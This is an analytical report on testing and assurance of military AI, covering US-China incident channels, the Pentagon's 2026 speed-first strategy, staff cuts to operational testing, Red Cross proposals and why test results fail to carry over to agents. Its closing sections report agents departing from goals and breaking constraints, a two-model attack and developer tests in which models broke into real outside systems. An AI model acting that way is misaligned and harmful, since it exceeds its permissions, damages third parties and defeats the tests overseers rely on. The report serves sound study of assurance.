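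States could share this information without publishing test results or naming weaknesses in particular systems. The United States and Britain already publish much of it, including the American test guidebooks and the British directive on dependable AI. China's armed forces publish far less, so a common standard would require them to change more.

Publication could backfire if governments used it mainly to boast. If a navy insists that its software almost never fails, a rival has good reason to doubt the navy when it later reports a failure. The navy would do better to explain which kinds of errors it expects and how its crews respond to them.

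The practices show that specialists from rival states can agree on the substance of testing, though the practices do not bind any government. The experts leave open which practices might become part of a political or legal agreement, and they advise caution until states have more experience with these systems.

### What states had agreed by late 2026

Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre, who have both worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, proposed several confidence-building measures in *AI and International Stability* (2021). They suggested that states be more open about their testing, mark autonomous vehicles so that others can recognize them, and keep them out of certain areas. They also proposed an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modeled on the 1972 US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for ships and aircraft operating close together.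 Under that agreement, the two navies met every year to discuss problems.

In 2023 OpenAI and a laboratory at the University of California, Berkeley, extended the idea to foundation models at a workshop. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (Shoker, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) lists the workshop's proposals, including crisis hotlines, information sharing about incidents and evaluations, joint red-team exercises and ways to identify AI-generated content.

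Governments have moved more slowly. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In Beijing in May 2026, President Trump and Xi agreed to begin a government dialogue on AI. One early aim was to keep criminals and other non-state actors from exploiting advanced models, and *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported plans for a protocol to do this.

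The leaders went further in Washington in September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) lists the AI dialogue, a communication channel for AI incidents, and a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention that the two militaries will conclude "as soon as possible". *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the American text, which uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI, where the Chinese text uses "AI". The difference may be only one of vocabulary, but it shows the need for a taxonomy. An American official might take "super intelligence" to mean only the most powerful models, while a Chinese official might expect a call about a failed radar classifier.

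Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on November 10 that the two countries also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This resembles Kahl's proposed exchange of testing procedures, but Bessent did not say it would cover military systems. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

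The military memorandum would be more useful after a shooting at sea. The Chinese defense ministry reported that a joint working group on crisis communication met in Washington on November 2 and 3 (Global Times, *Chinese and US defense establishments maintain coordination on dialogues at different levels*, 2026). Later that month, Tserkovny relayed a South China Morning Post report that divisions within the US administration were slowing the talks (*The US and China Are Preparing a Memorandum to Prevent Military Incidents*, 2026, in Russian).

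Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes their agreement first as requiring human involvement in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and then as barring AI from acting autonomously in "major military actions". The second version might not cover a single shot fired by a frigate. Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

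Wider agreements contain less about reporting failures. The United States and China both supported a general call to action at the first summit on military AI, held in The Hague in 2023. At the next summit, in Seoul in 2024, the United States endorsed the document but China did not. In February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries at the summit in A Coruña, Spain, endorsed its declaration. According to Geopolitechs' *U.S. and China Decline to Join Military AI Responsibility Declaration*, China favors a central role for the United Nations and standards based on broad consensus.

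The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in December 2024 by 159 votes to 2, with Russia and North Korea opposed. The Assembly asked the secretary-general to collect states' views but did not create a system for reporting incidents. In November 2026, governments at a UN conference agreed to start drafting rules for autonomous weapons, which is a separate issue from telling a rival about a malfunction.

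### Hidden software, secrets and deception

Kahl argues that the difficulty of inspecting AI systems may prevent stricter agreements. Arms control is difficult when inspectors cannot tell military equipment from civilian equipment. AI makes this harder because the same software may run on military and civilian networks, and because a drone or satellite that uses AI can look exactly like one that does not. To tell the difference, inspectors would need such deep access that each side would fear espionage.

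One reply is to regulate behavior that outsiders can observe. States could give notice of any exercise with more than an agreed number of uncrewed aircraft, whether or not the aircraft use AI. The Incidents at Sea Agreement similarly regulated how ships maneuvered near each other, so neither navy had to inspect the other's equipment. This approach would miss AI that gives advice inside a headquarters, because outsiders can't see it.

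Another objection is that disclosure reveals weaknesses. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports former US officials as saying that AI safety talks could give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Chinese officials have good reason to expect this and say little. Sharing procedures instead of code reduces the risk, but procedures can also reveal weaknesses. If a navy's standards do not require tests under heavy jamming, a rival might guess that its systems perform badly in those conditions. States should therefore describe how they make and check decisions about testing, but keep each system's test conditions and results secret.

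Deception is harder to answer, because a state that has attacked deliberately can also call to report a malfunction. Suppose that, after losing the patrol aircraft, the rival thinks there is a 40% chance that the attack was deliberate. It expects such a call after 95% of real malfunctions, but also after 80% of deliberate attacks, since lying is cheap. The call then lowers its estimate only to 36%:

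(0.4 × 0.8) / (0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.95) ≈ 0.36.

Now suppose the navy also withdraws the frigate and hands over a record of the engagement in a format agreed beforehand. If only 10% of deliberate attackers would do both, and the other figures stay the same, the estimate falls to about 7%. The figures are invented, but they illustrate why a hotline alone may achieve little. A report becomes persuasive when it comes with actions that an attacker would be reluctant to take, or with records that are hard to fake at short notice.

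Another concern, raised by some Chinese strategists, is that safer encounters could encourage US forces to operate near China's coast, which China wants to discourage. Beijing has also used military talks as leverage. In August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, China suspended maritime safety talks held under a 1998 agreement. They did not resume until April 2024. IAPS based its proposed dialogue on the format of those talks. A separate technical channel might survive political disputes better, but only if both governments agree in advance to keep it open when relations worsen.

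### Measures that need no inspectors

Several of the proposals can work without formal verification. States can use a common taxonomy without believing that the other side is honest. Either government can test a hotline by calling it, and cryptographic codes can confirm who sent a message. A state can compare notices of large exercises with what its satellites and radars detect. Publishing test standards is useful even if rivals doubt them, because legislators and allies can ask whether the armed forces follow them.

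Promises about what happens inside a system are weak because they are hard for a rival to verify. A missile looks the same whether a person or software authorized its launch. A state could omit embarrassing entries from an error log, and might never detect a rival's interference with its nuclear command network. Such promises can still help a government discipline its own forces, but an opponent would be unwise to rely on them in a crisis.

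Even an honest notice can fail if it does not reach the right people. In January 1995, Norway notified Russia before Norwegian and American scientists launched a research rocket, but the notice did not reach the Russian radar crew. The crew reported a possible missile attack, and President Yeltsin activated his nuclear briefcase. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for regular contact before an emergency. To help check whether such contact works, officials could send unannounced test messages at night and on holidays and measure how long they take to reach someone who can order a ship to hold fire.

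Each state could record what share of the other's large exercises it was notified of in advance. Wars are too rare to reveal a trend, so counts of dangerous encounters would be more informative, though these counts can still mislead. American officials credited the Incidents at Sea Agreement with making encounters safer, but US–Soviet relations were improving at the same time.

Researchers could separate these effects in crisis games by giving some teams, chosen at random, a summary of the rival's test procedures and a prompt report of the malfunction. If 40% of teams retaliated without this information and 20% did so with it, researchers would need about 80 games of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. The results would be only suggestive, because players do not face the pressures of real leaders. A real failure would provide stronger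 evidence if one side promptly reported it and records later showed that the report persuaded the other side's leaders to wait. Governments may keep such records secret for decades.

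## The case for fielding quickly and learning in use

Withheld test sets, security reviews and talks with rivals all take time, and troops go without better tools while they wait. Advocates of fielding quickly consider this delay the larger danger, and their view guides US policy in 2026. They argue that AI models age in months, so a force that approves them slowly always fights with old ones. They also think people who depend on a system learn things about it that no tester would have thought to check.

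Even people who want more testing agree that approval is slow. Kane and Chaudhry report that a single authorization to run software on a military network can take 12 to 18 months. They cite a mid-2026 survey of Pentagon decision-makers in which nobody reported a time under six months. If a developer releases a new version every four months, a headquarters that waits 18 months receives a model the developer has already replaced four times.

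An invented example shows what such delay can cost. A headquarters receives 100 important reports a month, and its present software overlooks 10 of them. A new model would overlook only five, so the staff lose 30 reports if they wait six months for it. But there is also a 10% chance that the new model has a hidden fault that makes it overlook 40 reports a month. If the staff install it at once, and would need m months to notice the fault and go back to the old software, their expected gain over the six months is

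0.9 × 30 − 0.1 × 30m = 27 − 3m reports.

A one-month test that always caught the fault would leave five months of use and an expected gain of 22.5 reports. Installing the model at once is therefore better if the staff would notice the fault within a month and a half; otherwise, testing first is better. Either is better than a six-month approval. But the calculation assumes that all errors do equal harm and that the staff can recover from them. A single false report of an attack could do more damage than thousands of overlooked reports, and going back to the old software would not undo that damage.

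US Transportation Command, which moves troops and cargo for the other commands, tried learning in use during the war with Iran. Vincent (2026), in *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*, reports that the command moved data scientists from a separate building onto the floor of its operations center. They had to deliver a first version of each tool within 24 hours, then improve it using the operators' comments. In the first two weeks they built about 33 apps. One searched State Department cables for news that affected transport, such as restrictions on overflights. Another took about 15 seconds to summarize the previous day's movements and delays, a task that had kept four or five people busy for hours.

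A test planner could hardly have specified these tools in advance, because nobody knew which problems the war would bring. But the work was logistics, where many errors soon become obvious. For example, an operator will notice if an aircraft that the app lists as on time has not arrived. It is much harder to notice when the search tool wrongly leaves out a cable, and the time saved does not show how often that happened.

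Use also produces far more data than trials do. If 20 frigates each track 150 airliners a day, the fleet tracks 3,000 in one day, as many as in the imaginary sea trials, and in more kinds of weather and traffic. These tracks count as evidence only if somebody later establishes what each contact was. If crews can do this for one track in 50, the fleet needs 50 days to match the trials.

### The January 2026 strategy

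Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made this reasoning official on January 9, 2026, in an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He calls military AI a race in which "speed wins" and says the danger of moving too slowly outweighs "the risks of imperfect alignment".

Hegseth does not define "alignment", which AI developers generally use to mean that a system pursues the goals people intend. The strategy applies his ranking both to an assistant that sometimes ignores a formatting instruction, where it is plausible, and to software that recommends targets, where it is much less plausible.

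The strategy makes deploying new models within 30 days of their public release a primary criterion for choosing vendors. It also creates a Barrier Removal Board, which meets monthly and can waive any requirement not set by statute. Hegseth lists test and evaluation among the areas where the department must eliminate "blockers", along with data sharing, contracting and hiring. The board cannot waive the law under which the Pentagon's director of operational testing approves the test plans of major weapon programs. But much of the department's detailed guidance on testing AI is only policy, so the board could presumably waive it.

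Hegseth wants the department to learn from experience. He orders "continuous field experimentation", with feedback from operators within days, and seven "pace-setting projects" in which failure is supposed to speed up learning. One of the projects, Ender's Foundry, is meant to improve simulations, which testers could also use.

The strategy's weak point is that it does not require a count of errors or of faults discovered after fielding. Department officials must report how quickly the projects deploy AI, how much people use it and how it affects missions, and future funding depends mainly on use and mission impact. Officials could include errors under mission impact, but a manager whose budget depends on heavy use has little reason to look for them. Fast acquisition has a related problem, according to an article summarized by the Naval Postgraduate School (2026). Leaders get credit for quick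 delivery, while the maintenance failures and rising costs often appear years later, when someone else is in charge.

### What is wrong with existing tests

Advocates of speed have support from the Defense Science Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the Pentagon. *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, summarizes two of the board's 2024 reports. In May a board task force concluded that digital engineering, if done properly, can improve the cost, schedule and performance of complex programs. It urged the services to invest in the necessary staff and infrastructure and to adopt these methods sooner in testing. In August the board called for a strategic shift in how the Pentagon acquires weapons, after Congress asked for ways to make testing faster and more efficient.

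In December 2025, GAO compared the Pentagon's test policies with the practices of leading companies, which involve testers from the start, test in repeated cycles and consult users throughout. These companies also use digital twins, virtual copies of a product on which engineers can try out changes. The Pentagon's policies for software and urgent needs included some of these practices, but its policies for the two acquisition routes that account for most weapons spending largely did not. The department fully accepted seven of GAO's 13 recommendations and partly accepted five.

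However, GAO does not blame testing for most of the delay. In June 2025 it found that 79 major programs expected to take about 12 years on average to deliver their first capabilities, up from 10 years for a similar group in 2019. Program managers often cite problems found in tests as the reason, but GAO says the original plans were frequently unrealistic and the tests only revealed this. If so, skipping a test will speed up delivery but leave the weapon's faults in place.

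GAO wants testers to start earlier, while Hegseth has mostly tried to reduce their power to delay a program. His November 2025 overhaul of weapons buying included some of what GAO asked for, such as modern test infrastructure, but also called for less oversight of tests.

### Memorandum 11 and its deadlines

The presidential memorandum of June 2026 calls for speed and assurance together. In it, the White House tells agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and to make the most advanced models available "without delay". It also requires rigorous testing. (Kane and Chaudhry attribute the 30-day rule to this memorandum, but it comes from Hegseth's strategy.)

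The memorandum's defenders see no contradiction between speed and safeguards. Nguyen, one of two experts who assessed it for the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks it requires both. Horowitz, the other, finds more continuity with President Biden's policy than the White House admits, but questions whether people will trust this administration to carry out the parts about responsible use.

Three of the memorandum's deadlines matter most for assurance:

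- By September 3, the secretary of war had to update Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.
- By October 3, defense and intelligence officials had to submit standardized methods for testing national security AI.
- By the same date, they had to develop a joint strategy for AI risk management and assurance, including baseline security practices.

The Pentagon does not appear to have issued the new directive by early December. The current version dates from January 2023. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), it guides procedures for ensuring that autonomous weapons work as intended, stay within geographic limits and allow people to stop them.

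A late directive could be better than a hurried one. In a June letter, Senator Gallego (2026) doubted that 90 days was enough time to analyze the risks. He warned that an accident could lead another country to withdraw US access to its bases or airspace, which gives adversaries a reason to cause an accident by manipulating a hastily fielded system.

The drafters also have to decide what the directive covers. Tan (2026) argues in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* for updating the existing definitions, because people still disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the term "autonomous weapon" to the software that combines sensor data and selects targets, as well as the drone that strikes them. Much of the software the Pentagon now wants to field fastest might then need a weapons review.

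Outsiders can't easily check whether the agencies met the October deadlines. Both documents go to White House officials for review before publication, so the agencies may have finished them on time without releasing anything. Once the documents are published, someone will still have to apply them, and Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum neither makes an office responsible for assurance nor provides money for it. The memorandum says who must write the test methods, but not who will use them to test each new model.

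### Cuts to the operational-test office

Congress created the office of the Pentagon's director of operational test and evaluation in 1983 to oversee the services' tests and report on them independently. On May 27, 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military personnel in a Department of Defense memo, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation*. He said a review had found redundant work, not required by law, that hindered rapid deployment. He later explained the wider policy in a speech: "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk."

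Press figures for the cut differ because they measure different things. A defense official told DefenseScoop that the office had 94 people beforehand, 82 of them civilians, so Defense One's *Hegseth halves staff of Pentagon’s testing-oversight office* (2025) described a cut of about half. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025) put the remaining staff at 46, apparently because it counted one senior executive separately, and said 100 to 200 contractors would also go. The 80% figure, from a headline cited by Sen. Warren's office (2026), refers to the budget.

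GAO counted the office's authorized civilian posts, including vacant ones. Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that these fell from 126 to 30 and then recovered to 45. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* reports that 106 of the original 126 were filled. GAO's count is the most useful because it measures the cut and the partial recovery in the same way. By this measure, the office first lost 76% of its civilian posts and was still 64% below the original number in January 2026. A GAO table that breaks the posts down by area adds up to only 89 before the cut, perhaps because it omits units that Hegseth's reorganization abolished. Even from 89, a fall to 45 is a loss of about half.

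The number of programs it oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some programs left the list because they had finished testing, been canceled or merged with others, and some because the office decided it no longer needed to oversee them. Even so, there were nearly four programs for each civilian post in January 2026, compared with about two before the cut, or three if the office had 89 posts then.

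GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reports that staff told auditors they now had more programs, some in fields they did not know well. They thought this made it more likely that weapons would reach troops with undocumented shortcomings. When a support contract stopped, the office's access to test data was disrupted for about two months. It also oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programs on the "middle tier" route, a fast route for prototypes and early fielding that officials expect to grow.

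Advocates of speed can fairly reply that the services still run their own tests and that most of these programs are not mainly about AI. Former officials told Defense One that the cuts might weaken the Pentagon's second opinions without affecting safety. GAO also did not confirm any case of the cuts letting a defective weapon reach troops, but that is weak reassurance because a smaller office is less likely to find such a case.

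### Staffing for responsible AI

The Pentagon's AI office has a division for Responsible AI, the department's term for its approach to making AI safe and trustworthy. Officials intended this work to speed up adoption, expecting people to take up a tool sooner if they trusted it. In October 2026, GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* reported that the AI office had problems with staffing and with coordinating the many organizations involved. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that only three of the 10 authorized posts were filled in February.

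The department reported 378 uses of AI that month, or 126 for each person in the division. The ratio exaggerates the problem, because the services and agencies are responsible for carrying out the policy, and the central office mainly provides guidance and tools. But three people can't write guidance for new kinds of AI, train others to apply it and learn from the results at the pace Hegseth wants. Kane and Chaudhry say the division began to develop clearer test procedures in the spring of 2026, then lost staff to a federal buyout program and an order to return to the office.

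They also report that the Pentagon had not set up three bodies that Congress authorized in the defense act for fiscal year 2026, although the deadlines had passed. These were a testing sandbox, a team to evaluate models and a committee to settle who is accountable for AI oversight. The first two would have helped the department test models quickly.

### Agent Network and the July demonstrations

Hegseth's strategy required the pace-setting projects to hold their first demonstrations with users within six months, by July 9, 2026. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed this deadline and had not commented on the projects' status.

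The second part of this claim is wrong. On June 25, the Pentagon announced the launch of Agent Network, one of the seven projects, according to MeriTalk. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* names the regional commands for the Pacific, Europe and Latin America as partners. It says the agents will not select or strike targets by themselves, and promises rigorous testing during development and fielding.

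*Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) reports that the department had recently chosen 25 companies for the second event of Swarm Forge, a project that looks for new ways to use AI in combat. The Department of War's *Launch of Agent Designer* describes a tool on GenAI.mil, the department-wide portal, that lets any of the department's 3 million personnel build an AI assistant without writing code.

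The claim about missed demonstrations may still be right. The announcement of Agent Network describes a launch but does not mention a demonstration by users, and a department can announce a project long before anyone outside the development team has tried it. But project leaders report progress to senior officials every month, so they could have held demonstrations without telling the public. To settle the matter, the Pentagon would need to publish the date of each demonstration, who used the system and what went wrong.

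### Whether automated testing can deliver both

Most people in this debate want some speed and some assurance. They disagree about whether faster fielding necessarily means less assurance, or whether automated testing can deliver both.

Optimists point out that a computer can run thousands of tests on a new model overnight, well within the 30 days. If the model fails, its developers find out the next morning instead of a year later. GAO's study of leading companies partly supports this view, since those companies test continually and still deliver quickly. But they mostly know how customers will use their products, and they seldom face an enemy who tries to make the products fail.

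Automation also saves less labor than it seems. People still have to write the tests, collect data from new theaters and judge answers when more than one could be correct. The Pentagon's plans for modern testing require highly skilled staff, so the cuts are hard to reconcile with the promise of faster tests. The common evaluation harness the government requested in March would help, if a company delivers it.

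Kane and Chaudhry sensibly suggest that the department give rapidly changing models provisional security approval and monitor them continuously, while still requiring an independent team to check each model's performance before anyone uses it for targeting. Provisional approval with monitoring would remove much of the present delay. In 2024 evaluations by the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, the Maven targeting system identified objects correctly 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. The system may have improved a great deal since then, but only another such comparison would show whether it has.

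The Pentagon could test the optimists' claim. Engineers could plant known faults in 100 copies of a model, then give the copies to an automated test suite for a day and to an independent team for a month. If the suite found 90 of the faults and the team found 95, officials could check whether the five additional faults were serious enough to justify the longer wait. They would be if they led the model to mistake an exercise for an attack, but not if they only caused formatting errors.

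To find out how well people learn in use, the department would have to record when each fault first caused an error, when somebody noticed it and when engineers repaired it. In the earlier example, installing the model at once was the better choice only if the staff noticed its fault within a month and a half. Nobody outside the Pentagon knows whether staff usually take a day or a year to notice a fault. The department could also randomly assign some headquarters to receive a new model after 30 days and others to receive it after two more months of testing. If the early group did better work without making serious errors more often, the extra tests would be hard to justify for that kind of task.

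Such a trial would reveal little about rare disasters. If 40 headquarters used a model for a year without a catastrophic error, the true rate could still be as high as 7.2% per headquarters per year. A force that measured that risk only through use would need many more years without a disaster, and most of those years would be peaceful, when a false warning is less likely to start a war.

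## The case that tests cannot vouch for some systems and uses

Some critics argue that armed forces should not use AI where neither trials nor experience in service can show that catastrophic errors are rare enough, and that they need not wait years to see how often disasters occur before ruling it out. Their case rests partly on the safety standards that engineers apply to nuclear reactors and partly on the law of war. Both arguments depend on whether test results still hold for the system that operators use.

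### Safety standards older than AI

The engineering argument comes mainly from the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large AI companies. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) draws on the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and later developed ways to analyze the risks of nuclear power. Starr held that nobody can call a technology safe enough without first deciding how much risk the public will accept. For nuclear power, he proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, similar to the risks of daily life. In a democracy, experts would estimate the risk, and elected officials and regulators would set the limit.

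Khlaaf and West say that nobody has set such a limit for AI, so companies have set their own and used the race with China to justify lax ones. Khlaaf and West call this "safety revisionism", in which companies keep engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" but drop the requirements behind them. They argue that, by established principles, many AI systems would be too unsafe and insecure for military use. The New Lines Institute (2026), a think tank, goes further and says that today's general-purpose models cannot meet the bar for safety-critical uses. It cites problems with reliability, with understanding how the models work and with intervening while they run.

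Tests alone can seldom demonstrate the very low failure rates that such uses demand. The US military's safety standard, MIL-STD-882, suggests defining an "improbable" accident as one with a less than one-in-a-million chance of occurring over a system's life. Showing this would take about three million trials without an accident, according to the sample-size formula. Conventional software would need as many trials, but its engineers can add evidence by tracing requirements to code, whereas the evidence for a learned model must come almost entirely from tests.

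The UK Ministry of Defence sometimes accepts AI that carries no greater risk than the person it replaces. Khlaaf and West reject human performance as a yardstick because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Their objection has some merit. If 20 frigate crews each misidentify one airliner in 1,000, they will usually misidentify different aircraft, but 20 copies of one classifier may all misidentify the same aircraft, perhaps because an enemy has learned how to cause the error. However, refusing the comparison could leave a force relying on people who make more errors of every kind. The force would do better to require that AI make no more errors than people do, and also to set limits on failures that no person would make.

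Khlaaf has also criticized the focus on human oversight and company "red lines" in the Pentagon's negotiations with Anthropic and OpenAI. In Khlaaf's view, the real problem is that generative AI makes things up and is often right only about half the time. Accuracy depends on the task, however, and a model may be almost always right about shipping schedules but usually wrong about camouflaged vehicles. A force that wants to use such a model for targeting should therefore have to report how accurate it is at targeting.

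### Uses that the Red Cross would prohibit

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) starts from the law of war. It defines autonomous weapons as those that select targets and apply force to them without human intervention. According to the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), users of these weapons probably will not know who or what a weapon will strike, or when and where.

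The ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to draft rules that governments were discussing at the UN in August:

- a ban on autonomous weapons that people trigger by their presence, proximity or contact, or whose target profile represents people
- a rule limiting other autonomous weapons to objects that are military by nature, such as missiles, tanks, radars and warships

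The ban resembles the 1997 treaty against anti-personnel mines, which also go off without anyone choosing the victim. The second rule would exclude objects whose status can change. The ICRC's example is a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while, then returns to civilian use before the weapon strikes.

The ICRC doubts that autonomous weapons aimed at people could be used in any realistic battle without a significant risk of unlawful attacks, including on soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. It also fears that police, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons. Tests can address only the first concern, for example by measuring how often software fails to recognize a surrender.

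Opponents of a ban reply that existing law already forbids unlawful attacks with any weapon, and that a machine that does not panic might kill fewer civilians than a frightened soldier. The second point is a prediction about performance, so it also depends on tests that resemble battle.

The draft rules rely heavily on testing. They would prohibit autonomous weapons whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires. States would have to test autonomous weapons in realistic and varied conditions and ensure that they identify, select and engage targets predictably and reliably. If test results do not carry over to the fielded system, a state could complete every required test and still not know whether its weapon can be used lawfully.

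ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that governments meeting in Geneva agreed on November 21, 2026 to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028. They did not agree to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had wanted to launch negotiations on a rulebook, but the talks took place under a convention that decides by consensus, so any of its 128 member countries can block a text. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) attributes the weaker result to opposition from major arms producers, including the United States, Russia and Israel, and notes that the legal force of any future rules is undecided. On December 3, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) called on governments to revisit a specific ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons.

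Other proposals concern nuclear weapons. GC REAIM is an international commission launched by the Dutch government. In the foreword to its *Responsible by Design* (2025), the chair, Byung-se Yun, proposes red lines on AI in nuclear decision-making. *AI in military decision-making*, by one of the commissioners, Garcia (2025), calls the integration of AI into nuclear command, control and communications the most serious long-term risk of military AI.

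### Eight assumptions behind a test result

Whether test results carry over is the subject of the paper by Richard and colleagues on agents in command and control. They screened 26 documents, mainly from American, British and NATO organizations, and extracted 240 test practices. For each one, they asked what it takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, which they sorted into four groups:

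- Specifiability: testers can sort the system's behavior into classes, specify its inputs in advance, and list the tools and other systems it connects to.
- Stability: repeated trials are independent samples of the same process, results stay valid until somebody changes the system, and its objective stays fixed.
- Composability: a component behaves inside the larger system much as it did in its own tests.
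- Supervisability: an operator understands the system well enough, and has enough time and authority, to stop it from doing harm.

The frigate's classifier satisfies most of these eight assumptions reasonably well, since it takes in radar tracks, outputs labels and keeps no memory. All eight are harder to satisfy when the system is an agent.

An agent's behavior is hard to sort into classes because it is a whole course of action. An agent can reach an acceptable answer through a forbidden step, such as using a tool without permission, so its answer cannot be judged by itself as a classifier's label can. The number of possible courses of action also grows rapidly with their length. In the case of the two unit reassignments, the force had complete lists of its units and the system's data feeds, but no list of the orders the system could compose from them.

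Testers also lose control of the inputs. The naval agent that chooses its own sensors affects how complete its picture of the surroundings is. If testers jam one ship's radar to measure the effect, the agent may respond by querying an aircraft it would otherwise have ignored. If the picture then gets worse, the testers cannot easily tell whether the jamming or the change of source is the cause.

In a coalition, even the list of connected systems may change overnight. Richard and colleagues describe a network in which each ally's agents report to a shared agent. When another country joins, it brings its own rules of engagement, secrecy rules and chain of authority. The list of connections that was tested is immediately out of date, and the other national authorities may have had no say in which systems now exchange information.

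The assumption that a system will behave the same way each time fails in a planning scenario. Two staffs give the same system the same information and receive different plans, although neither has made a mistake. Each plan may be sound, but a tester who saw only one would know little about the range of plans the system might propose.

Test results can also go out of date without a software update, as when the naval agent fills its memory with its own inferences. Wiping the memory would restore the tested system, but the agent could then no longer carry the picture from one watch to the next, as the navy wanted it to.

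The last stability assumption is that the system's objective stays fixed. Agents often break a goal into smaller ones and revise them as they work. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which agents gradually departed from their assigned goals during long tasks or under pressure. In other experiments they cite, many leading models broke constraints when pressed for results, and newer models were not reliably safer. Testers have no accepted measure for distinguishing this behavior from sensible adaptation.

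Composability fails most clearly when a planning agent divides its work among subagents. One plans supplies, another proposes strikes, and a third plans how to collect intelligence. Each result is valid on its own, but they conflict about where the forces will be and when. Human planners might have noticed the conflict when they talked to each other. Testing each subagent separately could not reveal it, because it appears only when the main agent combines their work.

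One agent's guess may also reach the next as a fact, so mistakes can gain authority as agents pass them along. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker combined two models and obtained unsafe output 43% of the time, although each model complied less than 3% of the time when attacked alone. The experiment shows that models that appear safe when tested separately can be unsafe together, but the 43% figure does not predict how often a command system would fail, because the attacker chose the combination deliberately.

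Richard and colleagues name supervisability, which depends on the operator as well as the machine, but do not assess ways to restore it.

Human staffs break several of these assumptions too. Two staffs often write different plans, officers forget which of their reports were inferences, and nobody tests a headquarters for every order it could issue. Armed forces rely on staffs anyway, but they have long experience of how people err. Different officers also tend to err differently, whereas agents built on the same model may share a fault.

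The paper makes a strong case against accepting ordinary test reports for agents at face value. However, it is weak evidence of how badly any particular agent would perform, because it includes no experiments and classified programs may already have better methods.

### How errors accumulate over many steps

An agent that gets 99.9% of its steps right sounds reliable. If an assignment takes 200 steps and the errors are independent, the chance of completing it without an error is

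0.999^200 ≈ 0.82.

Nearly one assignment in five will therefore contain at least one error. To complete 99% of assignments without error, the agent would need to get about 99.995% of its steps right, which allows one error in about 20,000 steps.

This calculation can be too pessimistic, because many errors are harmless and an agent may correct others. If the agent corrected half of its errors in time, about 90% of assignments would end without an uncorrected error. The calculation can also be too optimistic, because each step sets the conditions for the next and the steps are therefore not independent. Suppose the error rate is 0.1% for the first 100 steps and 0.3% for the rest, because the agent's notes have filled with doubtful conclusions. The chance of finishing an assignment without any errors then falls to 67%.

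A test that gave the agent one step at a time, with fresh notes, would miss the increase. Testers need to run complete assignments, starting from the kind of memory the agent will have in service. Each run counts as one trial, however many steps it contains, so strong evidence requires much more testing than it would if each step counted as a trial.

### Incidents in developers' own tests

The companies that build the most advanced models have had trouble controlling their own tests. In one case, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face's servers. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four others, which the company had disclosed since July 30. Anthropic had told its Claude models they were working in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet, and they broke into real outside systems. One model, Claude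 Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they did. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (CNN, August 2026) and *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (The Indian Express, September 2026) reported that Meta and Google had also confirmed intrusions.

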